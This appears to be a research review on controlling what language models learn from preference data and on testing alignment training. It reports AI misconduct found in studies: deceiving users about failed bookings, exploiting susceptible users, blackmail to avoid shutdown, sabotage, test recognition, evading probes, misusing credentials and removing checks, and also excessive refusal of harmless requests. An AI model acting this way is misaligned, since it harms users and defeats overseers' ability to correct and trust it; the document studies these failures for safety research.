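Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially, by amounts that varied with the trait and method. In one example, a user asked for an explanation of the lung disease sarcoidosis for a five-year-old. The model trained on the altered data described sneaky goblins making clumps in a fluffy pillow. With reward shaping, the model still used the pillow but compared the clumps to balls of cotton.

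Token filtering was less reliable, except on the goblin trait. Bhalla and colleagues explain that this trait consists of particular words, while the others are spread throughout an answer. The detection scores support this explanation, because the vectors identified formal and overconfident answers almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in finding words to remove. Deleting "henceforth" from a formal answer leaves its long sentences intact, and overconfidence comes partly from leaving out words such as "perhaps", which removing other words cannot fix.

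The researchers didn't test removing whole examples, because they knew exactly which ones they had altered, and removing those would have restored ordinary training.

Planted traits are probably easier to block than natural ones. The chosen and rejected answers in these pairs were written to differ in one trait, which comes close to the independence that the theory assumes. The developers knew what they had planted, so they could describe it precisely in an inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the altered answers and the examples used to extract the steering vectors, so the vectors may have matched the planted style unusually well.

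How researchers train a behaviour into a model also affects how easily they can find it inside the model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have odd habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the habits from the models' internal activity. Habits mixed into the original preference training were often harder to identify than habits added to a finished model.

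Bhalla and colleagues mixed their planted traits into the main training data, which makes their test more realistic than many earlier ones. But steering and reward shaping both need a clear internal signal for the behaviour, and a natural behaviour may not provide one as clear as the planted traits did. Szablewski and colleagues studied whether habits can be found, not whether they can be blocked, and their results varied considerably between habits and models.

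## How well the interventions worked on real preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also tried the interventions on the original Dolci data, which had no planted traits. The results depended heavily on the behaviour. The interventions made answers plainer and refusals more common, but did little to reduce invented links or the odd fan fiction.

### Formatting

After DPO on Dolci, Llama-3.1-8B used more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search, so the results don't depend on an AI judge. They expressed each result as a recovery:

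recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

If 10 per cent of answers contained tables before DPO, 50 per cent after ordinary DPO and 20 per cent with an intervention, the recovery is 30/40, or 75 per cent. A recovery above 100 per cent means the formatting became rarer than before DPO.

Token filtering and reward shaping worked best. With a suitable detector, they brought formatting back to roughly its earlier rates, and accuracy barely fell on 17 tests of mathematics, science and logic. However, the comparison scored methods by how well they restored the earlier rates of formatting that each run had not targeted, averaged across the different kinds, so a method aimed at bold text scored better if it also got rid of tables. This scoring suits a developer who wants plainer answers in general, but not one who wants to keep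 the tables.

When the researchers measured targeted and untargeted formatting separately, they found that most methods had strong side effects on the untargeted kinds. Many of these came from linear probes, which classify a token by a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. A probe for one kind of formatting in effect detected all kinds, so using one to reduce bold text also reduced emojis and tables.

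Inaccurate probes may explain some of the spillover, which a better probe might therefore remove. The F1 score measures how well a detector avoids both misses and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The linear probe in the main comparison scored only 0.60 at picking out the tokens of tables and 0.67 for bold text. A version trained on individually labelled tokens scored 0.89 and 0.85, but the researchers didn't use it in that comparison.

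Another limitation of reward shaping, which a better probe wouldn't remove, is that it changes how strongly the model learns from a whole pair. If the chosen answer contains both bold text and a table, discounting the pair because of the bold text also weakens what the model learns about tables, at least early in training. Token filtering can avoid this by leaving the table in place.

Methods based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but also removed less of the targeted formatting. This is probably because an autoencoder splits a behaviour such as bold text across several narrow features, and Bhalla and colleagues used only one feature for each kind of formatting. A narrow feature for bold text seldom responds to tables, so targeting it has little effect on them, but it also misses bold text that other features represent. If it detected 60 per cent of the bold text, the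 model would still learn the habit from the other 40 per cent. Combining all the features for bold text should remove more of it.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest, as future work, treating formatting as a hierarchy, with bold text and tables as branches of a general style. A developer could then subtract the general part from a bold-text score and act only on what remains.

### Refusing harmful requests

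In the refusal experiments, the researchers trained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three of them on Dolci and the largest on Tulu 3. Before DPO, they extracted a refusal direction from each model, which is the model's average internal activity on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. They used this direction to score every answer in the preference data.

Filtering then dropped the 5 per cent of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score most exceeded the chosen answer's. Reward shaping kept every pair but gave more weight to those that favoured refusal and less to those that favoured compliance.

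In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the average percentage of harmful responses across several safety tests. The second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 11.2 | 21.7 / 1.2 | 15.6 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 15.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 10.4 | 13.2 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 1.4 / 19.6 |
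| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 10.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.4 / 11.6 | 19.7 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 6.0 | 0.3 / 14.4 |

Both interventions kept most of DPO's capability gains. Ordinary DPO raised accuracy on the 17 tests by 3 to 12 percentage points, and accuracy with either intervention stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO's.

Bhalla and colleagues describe reward shaping in their main text as the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. These figures, from their appendix, don't support that claim well. Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses on all four models, but each model refused more harmless requests than after ordinary DPO, and three refused more of them than before DPO.

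The percentages for harmless requests are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests the test had 250 requests. If so, the increases over the models before DPO are only 7 requests for the 70B model and 11 for the 8B model, which could be due to chance. The increase of 23 requests for Olmo 3 7B and the increases over ordinary DPO are probably not due to chance.

Filtering was the better compromise. With it, all four models refused fewer harmless requests than they did before DPO, and three gave fewer harmful responses. The 8B model's harmful responses were practically unchanged. Filtering also requires no change to the training code. A developer who needs very few harmful responses would still prefer reward shaping, despite the extra refusals.

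Developers can trade off harmful responses against refusals of harmless requests by adjusting λ, the strength of reward shaping. The appendix lists only the best setting for each method, which for reward shaping on the two smaller models was the strongest λ tested. A weaker setting would probably have refused fewer harmless requests and allowed more harmful responses. The right value also differs between models. With the same λ, the 32B model refused 3.6 per cent of harmless requests and the 70B model refused 14.4 per cent.

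Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, and often did not improve them at all, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the published results. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether the method or the wording of the instruction was at fault. Changing one word of the instruction made a large difference in experiments by Wichers and colleagues.

### Behaviours tied to one kind of prompt

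The interventions did much worse on the four behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues found by starting from particular kinds of prompt. The table gives the best result for each behaviour. DPO had increased all four, and the last column shows how much of that increase the intervention undid.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best result | Method | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
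| Invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | Filtering out answers with links | 15% |
| Flattery on physics questions, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Reward shaping | 44% |
| Benchmarks recognised | 8% | 25% | 23% | Reward shaping | 12% |
| Fan fiction, average of seven elements | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Filtering by keyword | 7% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The researchers also selected the best of two to five runs for each behaviour, which tends to make an intervention look effective even when it does nothing. Four of the 14 runs did worse than ordinary DPO. In one of them, removing the whole group of prompts about benchmarks raised the recognition rate from 25 to 28 per cent.

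The effect on physics flattery was not statistically significant, but its consistency makes it more promising. As the researchers increased the strength of reward shaping from 0.5 to 4, the score fell from 2.17 to 1.80 and never rose. Random variation would be less likely to produce such a steady pattern.

To reduce invented links, the researchers removed 9,732 pairs (3.75 per cent of Dolci) whose chosen answers contained links. The number of invented links still rose almost tenfold during training. If the filter caught most of the answers with links, the model must have learned to invent them in some other way. It already gave some links before DPO, so training that favours longer and more thorough-looking answers might be enough to increase them.

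Bhalla and colleagues attribute these failures to overlap between the concepts. Flattery on physics questions combines a tone, a topic and a way of handling doubtful claims. Intervening on any one of these also affects many unrelated answers, and few preference pairs show all three together.

### Flattery in general and a playful tone

Flattery outside physics hardly changed either. Llama-3.1-8B already scored high on the 15 general sycophancy tests before DPO. Stronger reward shaping during DPO brought the score back to about that level but no lower. At very high strengths, accuracy on the capability tests fell while flattery stayed about the same.

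If the chosen and rejected answers flatter the user equally, reward shaping has no effect, however large λ is. The researchers used a probe to search Dolci for other flattering answers and found few clear examples outside the physics questions. With so few real differences in flattery, a large λ would mostly amplify accidental differences between answers, which may be why accuracy fell.

A playful tone was much easier to strengthen. The researchers applied reward shaping to all the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated how much more playful the resulting answers were than those of the ordinary DPO model. Playfulness rose steadily with λ, but average accuracy fell:

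| λ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −6.9 | −10.7 |

Each unit of λ lowered accuracy by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points. At λ = 8, the model lost about as much accuracy as DPO normally adds to a model of this kind. At λ = 32, its score on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5 per cent to almost zero. The playfulness rating can also mislead at high values of λ, because a model may keep a playful tone even when its answers stop making sense.

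Limiting the adjustment to relevant pairs largely avoided this side effect. In another experiment, the researchers wanted more poetic language, but only in creative writing. They used a language model to find about 6,400 pairs whose chosen answer was a story, poem, lyric or script, and applied reward shaping only to those. Average accuracy stayed between 0.9 points below and 0.3 points above the ordinary DPO result, even at λ = 64. On other kinds of request, the model's answers were almost identical to those of the ordinary DPO model.

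The poetic model also gained 40 Elo points on a creative writing test judged by an AI, equivalent to winning about 56 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. The gain is modest, but it shows that reward shaping can keep a change within a chosen scope. The researchers had thousands of suitable pairs and a clear signal for poetic language, unlike for flattery on physics questions.

### Steering that weakened the refusal direction

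Bhalla and colleagues also tried to increase refusals by steering. They selected pairs in which the chosen answer had a higher refusal score than the rejected one. They then steered the model away from refusal while it processed the chosen answer, which should make training strengthen refusal.

This intervention worked well on Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of harmful responses fell from 21.7 to 5.9 per cent, close to the result with reward shaping. On the 70B model it fell only from 19.7 to 17.9 per cent. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because the researchers tested up to 12 combinations of settings on the smaller models and only one or two on the larger ones.

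To see how training had changed the models, the researchers steered them by varying amounts on 200 new prompts. In most models, the share of refusals followed an S-shaped curve as the steering became stronger. Models trained with steering on chosen answers responded less to steering towards compliance.

Training changed the direction that controlled refusals and also reduced how much it controlled them. The researchers calculated a new direction from each trained model, and it worked better than the old one did after training. If training had only changed the direction, the new one should have worked as well as the old one did before training, but it was weaker.

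Suppose a refusal needs a strength of 2 along the direction, and steering subtracts 5. The model can fit the data by raising the strength to 7, which is what the researchers wanted. But its later layers can also learn to depend less on that direction and more on other signals. Steering then has less effect, and the model fits the data without becoming more inclined to refuse.

The researchers next steered the model on rejected answers. Many of these are refusals, and ordinary DPO trains the model to make them less likely. Steering away from refusal makes them less likely immediately, so training needs to change the weights less. The paper calls this steering "positive", presumably because it pushes the model in the same direction as the training data, but gives its strength as −10.

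On the 70B model, this version reduced harmful responses to 8.8 per cent. The model refused only 1.2 per cent of harmless requests, and its accuracy was about the same as after ordinary DPO. This is a better balance than reward shaping achieved on the same model, but the appendix gives detailed results for this version only on that model.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Many safety researchers hope to inspect a model's internal activity for deception or other problems that its answers don't reveal. If developers also train on that activity, a model might keep the problem and lose only the signs of it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion of the company's plans, calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique" and warns that optimising against an interpretability method eventually degrades it. One participant argues that choosing which parts of an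 update to keep doesn't help unless developers understand every part, because the training pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

The steering failure is a small example of this danger. The researchers trained against one internal direction, and it lost some of its influence. Filtering and reward shaping used the same direction without weakening it. Both methods took their scores from a frozen copy of the model, as in Goodfire's work on hallucinations. The danger therefore depends on how training uses an internal signal.

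This doesn't settle the dispute, for two reasons. First, the answers in DPO are fixed in advance, so the model had no opportunity to write new ones that would fool the detector. It would have that opportunity in reinforcement learning, even if the detector ran on a frozen copy of the model. Second, a safety inspector would mainly care whether a probe could still detect refusals, but the steering test measured only whether the direction still controlled them.

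Goodfire responds that developers should not fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its training loss. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, by a researcher who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, explains why. An intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can fit the data only by defeating it. If the model can also fit the data by learning something the developer wants, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the wanted behavior is to learn.

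The steering results fit this account. Steering opposed what the model was learning from the data when applied to chosen answers, and supplied part of the same change when applied to rejected answers. But Bhalla and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the failure, so a stronger test would be to use it to predict which new interventions will fail.

The same researcher worries more about developers who keep retraining a probe as the model changes, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, a developer can probably still train a new one afterwards to read the model. A commenter replies that reinforcement learning may be worse than training directly through a probe, because the model could learn to evade probes in general. Another commenter objects that AI companies may adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it hides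 problems, when they should first have to show that it doesn't.

Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools would have to use little compute, while those for the final test could be slower and more thorough. The company acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts. If they do, a model that evades the training tools might also evade the testing tools.

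In the comments on *themanxloiner's shortform*, Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wrote that he would endorse using such techniques to train a leading model only with a strong solution to this problem. He also suggested that controlling what a model learns from preference data might bring a "small but bounded capabilities uplift". According to the host's summary of *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and a colleague agreed that the techniques probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

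The objection is weak for emojis or a playful tone, because anyone can check the answers directly. It is much stronger for deception, where a developer may have no other way to discover that training has failed. Refusals fall in between, because developers can test them with harmful requests, but the tests may not include the requests that matter.

### Goodfire's claim of safer and more capable models

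Goodfire says in its summary of the research that its approach turns the trade-off between safety and performance into a "Pareto improvement", meaning that both get better. This is fair for filtering and reward shaping if we compare the results with the models before DPO and consider only harmful responses and accuracy. The one doubtful case is filtering on Llama-3.1-8B, which left harmful responses almost unchanged.

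The claim is weaker when the comparison is with ordinary DPO, the alternative most developers would use. With reward shaping, accuracy was about a point lower on two of the four models and about a point higher on the other two. Refusals of harmless requests also rose on every model, which makes the models less useful even if their test scores don't fall. The summary is more open about the other behaviours, and says that the interventions only partly reduced invented links and couldn't fully remove the flattery on physics questions.

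### Choosing a method for each kind of behaviour

Token filtering is the best starting point for controlling formatting. A text search can find emojis and bold text exactly, so a filter based on text search is a useful baseline for any internal detector. Sparse autoencoder features are worth trying when the aim is to reduce one kind of formatting and keep the rest, if the developer combines all the features for that kind.

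To reduce harmful responses, a developer should first remove the few per cent of pairs that most strongly favour compliance over refusal. If the model still gives too many harmful responses, reward shaping can reduce them further, with λ no larger than necessary. Steering on rejected answers is worth trying on large models, but steering on chosen answers risks weakening the refusal direction. Each trial should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

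Reward shaping is also the best choice for strengthening a tone, as long as the data contain plenty of pairs whose two responses differ in that tone. If the tone suits only some tasks, the developer should adjust only the pairs from those tasks.

None of the methods works reliably on a rare behaviour tied to one kind of prompt, or on flattery when the preferred and rejected answers barely differ in it. A developer should check whether the model also learns the habit from the earlier fine-tuning data, then rewrite the faulty answers or add pairs that contrast good and bad behaviour on those prompts. Goodfire plans to work on such rewrites next, and to predict what a model will learn from the new data before training.

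## Testing whether the trained change makes a model safer

Most of the results so far come from tests of the behaviour that researchers set out to change. A model can score well on such tests and still have a serious fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update had looked good in the company's tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

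### When the feedback rewards the wrong thing

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no separate figures for each change, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, had attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

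A modest change in the weight given to each training signal can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the frank answer leads by 0.4. At 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With a small β, even that slight lead would train the model to strongly favor the flattering answer.

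None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the trial, like the new reward, could miss sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when the trial results look good.

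Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulations that training on user ratings could do far more harm than this. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with a method similar to DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Another model played the users and gave the ratings. After each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained again.

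Some of the simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal and gave the model good ratings when it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. Others asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. These users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Probably not everyone who asks a chatbot for personal advice would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with only 2 per cent of users responding this way. The model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them to take drugs.

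Suppose that 2 users in 100 rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and the other 98 do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average reward of 0.96. Encouraging the two susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice raises it to 1. The gain is tiny, but the reward doesn't penalize this behaviour, so a model can learn to exploit susceptible users even when they are rare. A tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none of these users, and a standard benchmark may not include any. In Williams and colleagues' tests of sycophancy and toxicity, models trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

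The researchers' safeguards sometimes made the problem harder to see. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the benchmark scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

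These experiments used small models and simulated users, and the researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. But they found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update is the closest case from a widely used product, but OpenAI described general flattery, not the targeting of particular users. OpenAI's trial measured overall ratings and usage, so it would probably have missed such targeting.

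### When the improvement doesn't carry over

Even if the feedback rewards the right behaviour, the model may learn it only for situations like those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic with three fictional dilemmas. In one, a Claude model working as an agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds emails about his affair that it could use for blackmail. The other two offered chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

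The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of example answers and averaged its rate of misconduct over the three tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
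| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get answers with more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to act openly and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, as in self-distillation. The advice data were much less like the test. In these data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model explained what it thought the user should do. The model used no tools and didn't face a dilemma itself.

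The researchers also ran automated audits, in which another model looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the original tests had nearly eliminated misconduct on those tests, but it didn't reduce misconduct in the audits. The model trained on ethical advice had the best overall result, so what it learned applied well beyond giving advice.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the training data's subject from the effect of the answers' quality. For the advice data, Claude compared each draft answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit better. This is the revise-and-imitate method with written principles in place of a critique. Without the rewriting step, training on advice left misconduct at 19 per cent, barely below the original 22. The dilemma answers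 were not rewritten, and rewriting them might have made their lessons carry over better too.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of trials and that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so on this test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar dilemmas, so the later models' results are better evidence of a general improvement.

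A model may also do well on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives this explanation for Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests of misaligned behaviour. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas might make a model better at recognising them. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

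In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen an example in Sonnet 4, which was much more willing to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Lindsey's remark is compatible with the success with ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that carries over to other settings, and found several kinds. For example, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also persisted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But these experiments used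 models from 2025, and Lindsey was writing after more than a year of further work on stronger models. A developer should therefore assume that a change is narrow until tests in other settings show otherwise.

In a report on AI agents that design alignment training, Anthropic warns that audits by tools such as Petri, its automated auditor, are only a proxy for real-world misconduct. Anthropic had also not tested whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

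### Supervision or capability

Even if a model learns what an expert wanted and applies it widely, whether the training method is good for safety depends on what people use the method for.

The case for a safety benefit starts with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check. AI safety research has few of the automatic checks that help train models in mathematics and programming. If a few thousand expert critiques are enough to train a reliable grader, as Ye and Benton's results suggest, people could supervise much more safety research, and the field would be less likely to fall behind.

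The researchers who developed Imitation learning from Language Feedback made a related argument in 2023. Besides explaining a preference, a written comment can address each step of the work, so training puts less pressure on the model to get a good final score by any available means. People could concentrate on the most important mistakes, with AI assistants helping them write comments.

The same researchers acknowledged that their method doesn't solve scalable oversight. An expert who can't see a flaw in a plan won't mention it in the critique. An AI assistant's help may not be enough either, since they found that an early OpenAI model often wrote irrelevant or incorrect comments about code.

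The gain may be mainly general, because the method does not depend on the expert's aim. A company could collect critiques of sales messages or of plans for building more powerful models, and train on them as Ye and Benton did with critiques of plans for alignment research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to use such a method wherever good work is hard to check, and more capable models may be harder to supervise.

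I think the second argument fits the current evidence better. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a stronger model supervised a weaker one. Scalable oversight needs a weaker supervisor to oversee a stronger model, and success with a stronger supervisor is little evidence that this would work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones, for which this difference would matter most.

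A better experiment would have people, or a weaker model, critique work whose quality the researchers can establish independently. For instance, they could plant errors in the background material for a research plan and see which ones the trained model catches. They should count both the sound and the flawed plans that experts approve. If experts approved 65 of 100 plans before training and 82 afterwards, total approvals would have risen by 17. But if 10 of the plans approved before training and 20 of those approved afterwards were flawed, approvals of sound plans would have risen by only 7, while approvals of flawed plans would have doubled.

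Researchers could also have experts spend the same number of hours writing critiques for each of two similarly difficult tasks, such as finding sabotage in code and designing a more efficient way to train models. If the critiques helped much more with the first task, that would support the claim that the method improves safety more than general capabilities. Equal gains would suggest that the method is general-purpose and that its effect on safety depends on where developers use it.

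### A test plan

Suppose a developer has used feedback to make a model flatter users less. The developer should compare the new model with the one before training and with one that had the same training without the feedback. Without the second comparison, the developer can't tell whether the feedback or the rest of the training caused a difference. It also helps to choose the audits in advance and keep them out of the training data.

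| Test | What to run | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | New conversations in which users hold false beliefs or show weak work | Less praise, but the model still confirms false claims |
| Related behaviours | Requests that tempt the model to hide errors, invent evidence or encourage a risky decision | The model pleases users in another way |
| Excessive refusal | Harmless requests, and users whose claims are correct | The model refuses to help or contradicts people who are right |
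| Audits unlike the training data | Tasks with tools, long conversations and different system prompts | Good behaviour only in ordinary chats |
| Users who teach bad behaviour | Further training with a few users who reward harmful answers | Harm that appears only with those users |

The first two tests need different kinds of users, including people who seem dependent on the chatbot or easily persuaded. They also need separate results for each group, because Williams and colleagues' model would pass a test that reported only the average. The number of conversations also matters. If a model never fails in 300 independent conversations, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only in situations like those tested.

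Tests for excessive refusal should use the same intervention strength as the safety tests. On Dolci, reward shaping reduced harmful responses but increased refusals of harmless requests compared with ordinary DPO. Similarly, reducing flattery could make a model find fault with everything, so the test should include both users who are right and users who are wrong, as with the paired emails for the emoji rule.

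For the audits, OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misconduct. The agents can change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Developers should also test whether auditors can find a defect planted on purpose, because an audit that misses one offers little reassurance about unknown defects. In an exercise by Anthropic, one team trained a model with a known defect, and four others tried to find it without being told what it was.

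Reading a model's written reasoning does not replace such audits. When Williams and colleagues had their model reason before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an auditor to read.

Some faults will still appear only in real use. OpenAI describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. As in the emoji example, it applied an instruction too broadly, but with more serious consequences, and few developers would have thought to test for this. A gradual release limits the damage from such mistakes if the developer looks at more than user ratings and can quickly restore the previous version.

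The last test in the table matters most for a model that keeps learning from its users. The developer can simulate a small group of users who reward a harmful answer, train on their feedback along with everyone else's, and repeat this with larger and smaller groups. If a filter removes the harmful answers, the developer should look for subtler ones that take their place, as happened with the bookings. Williams and colleagues warn that a chatbot's memory could let users teach it harmful behaviour that appears only with their own profiles, so the test has to include those profiles.
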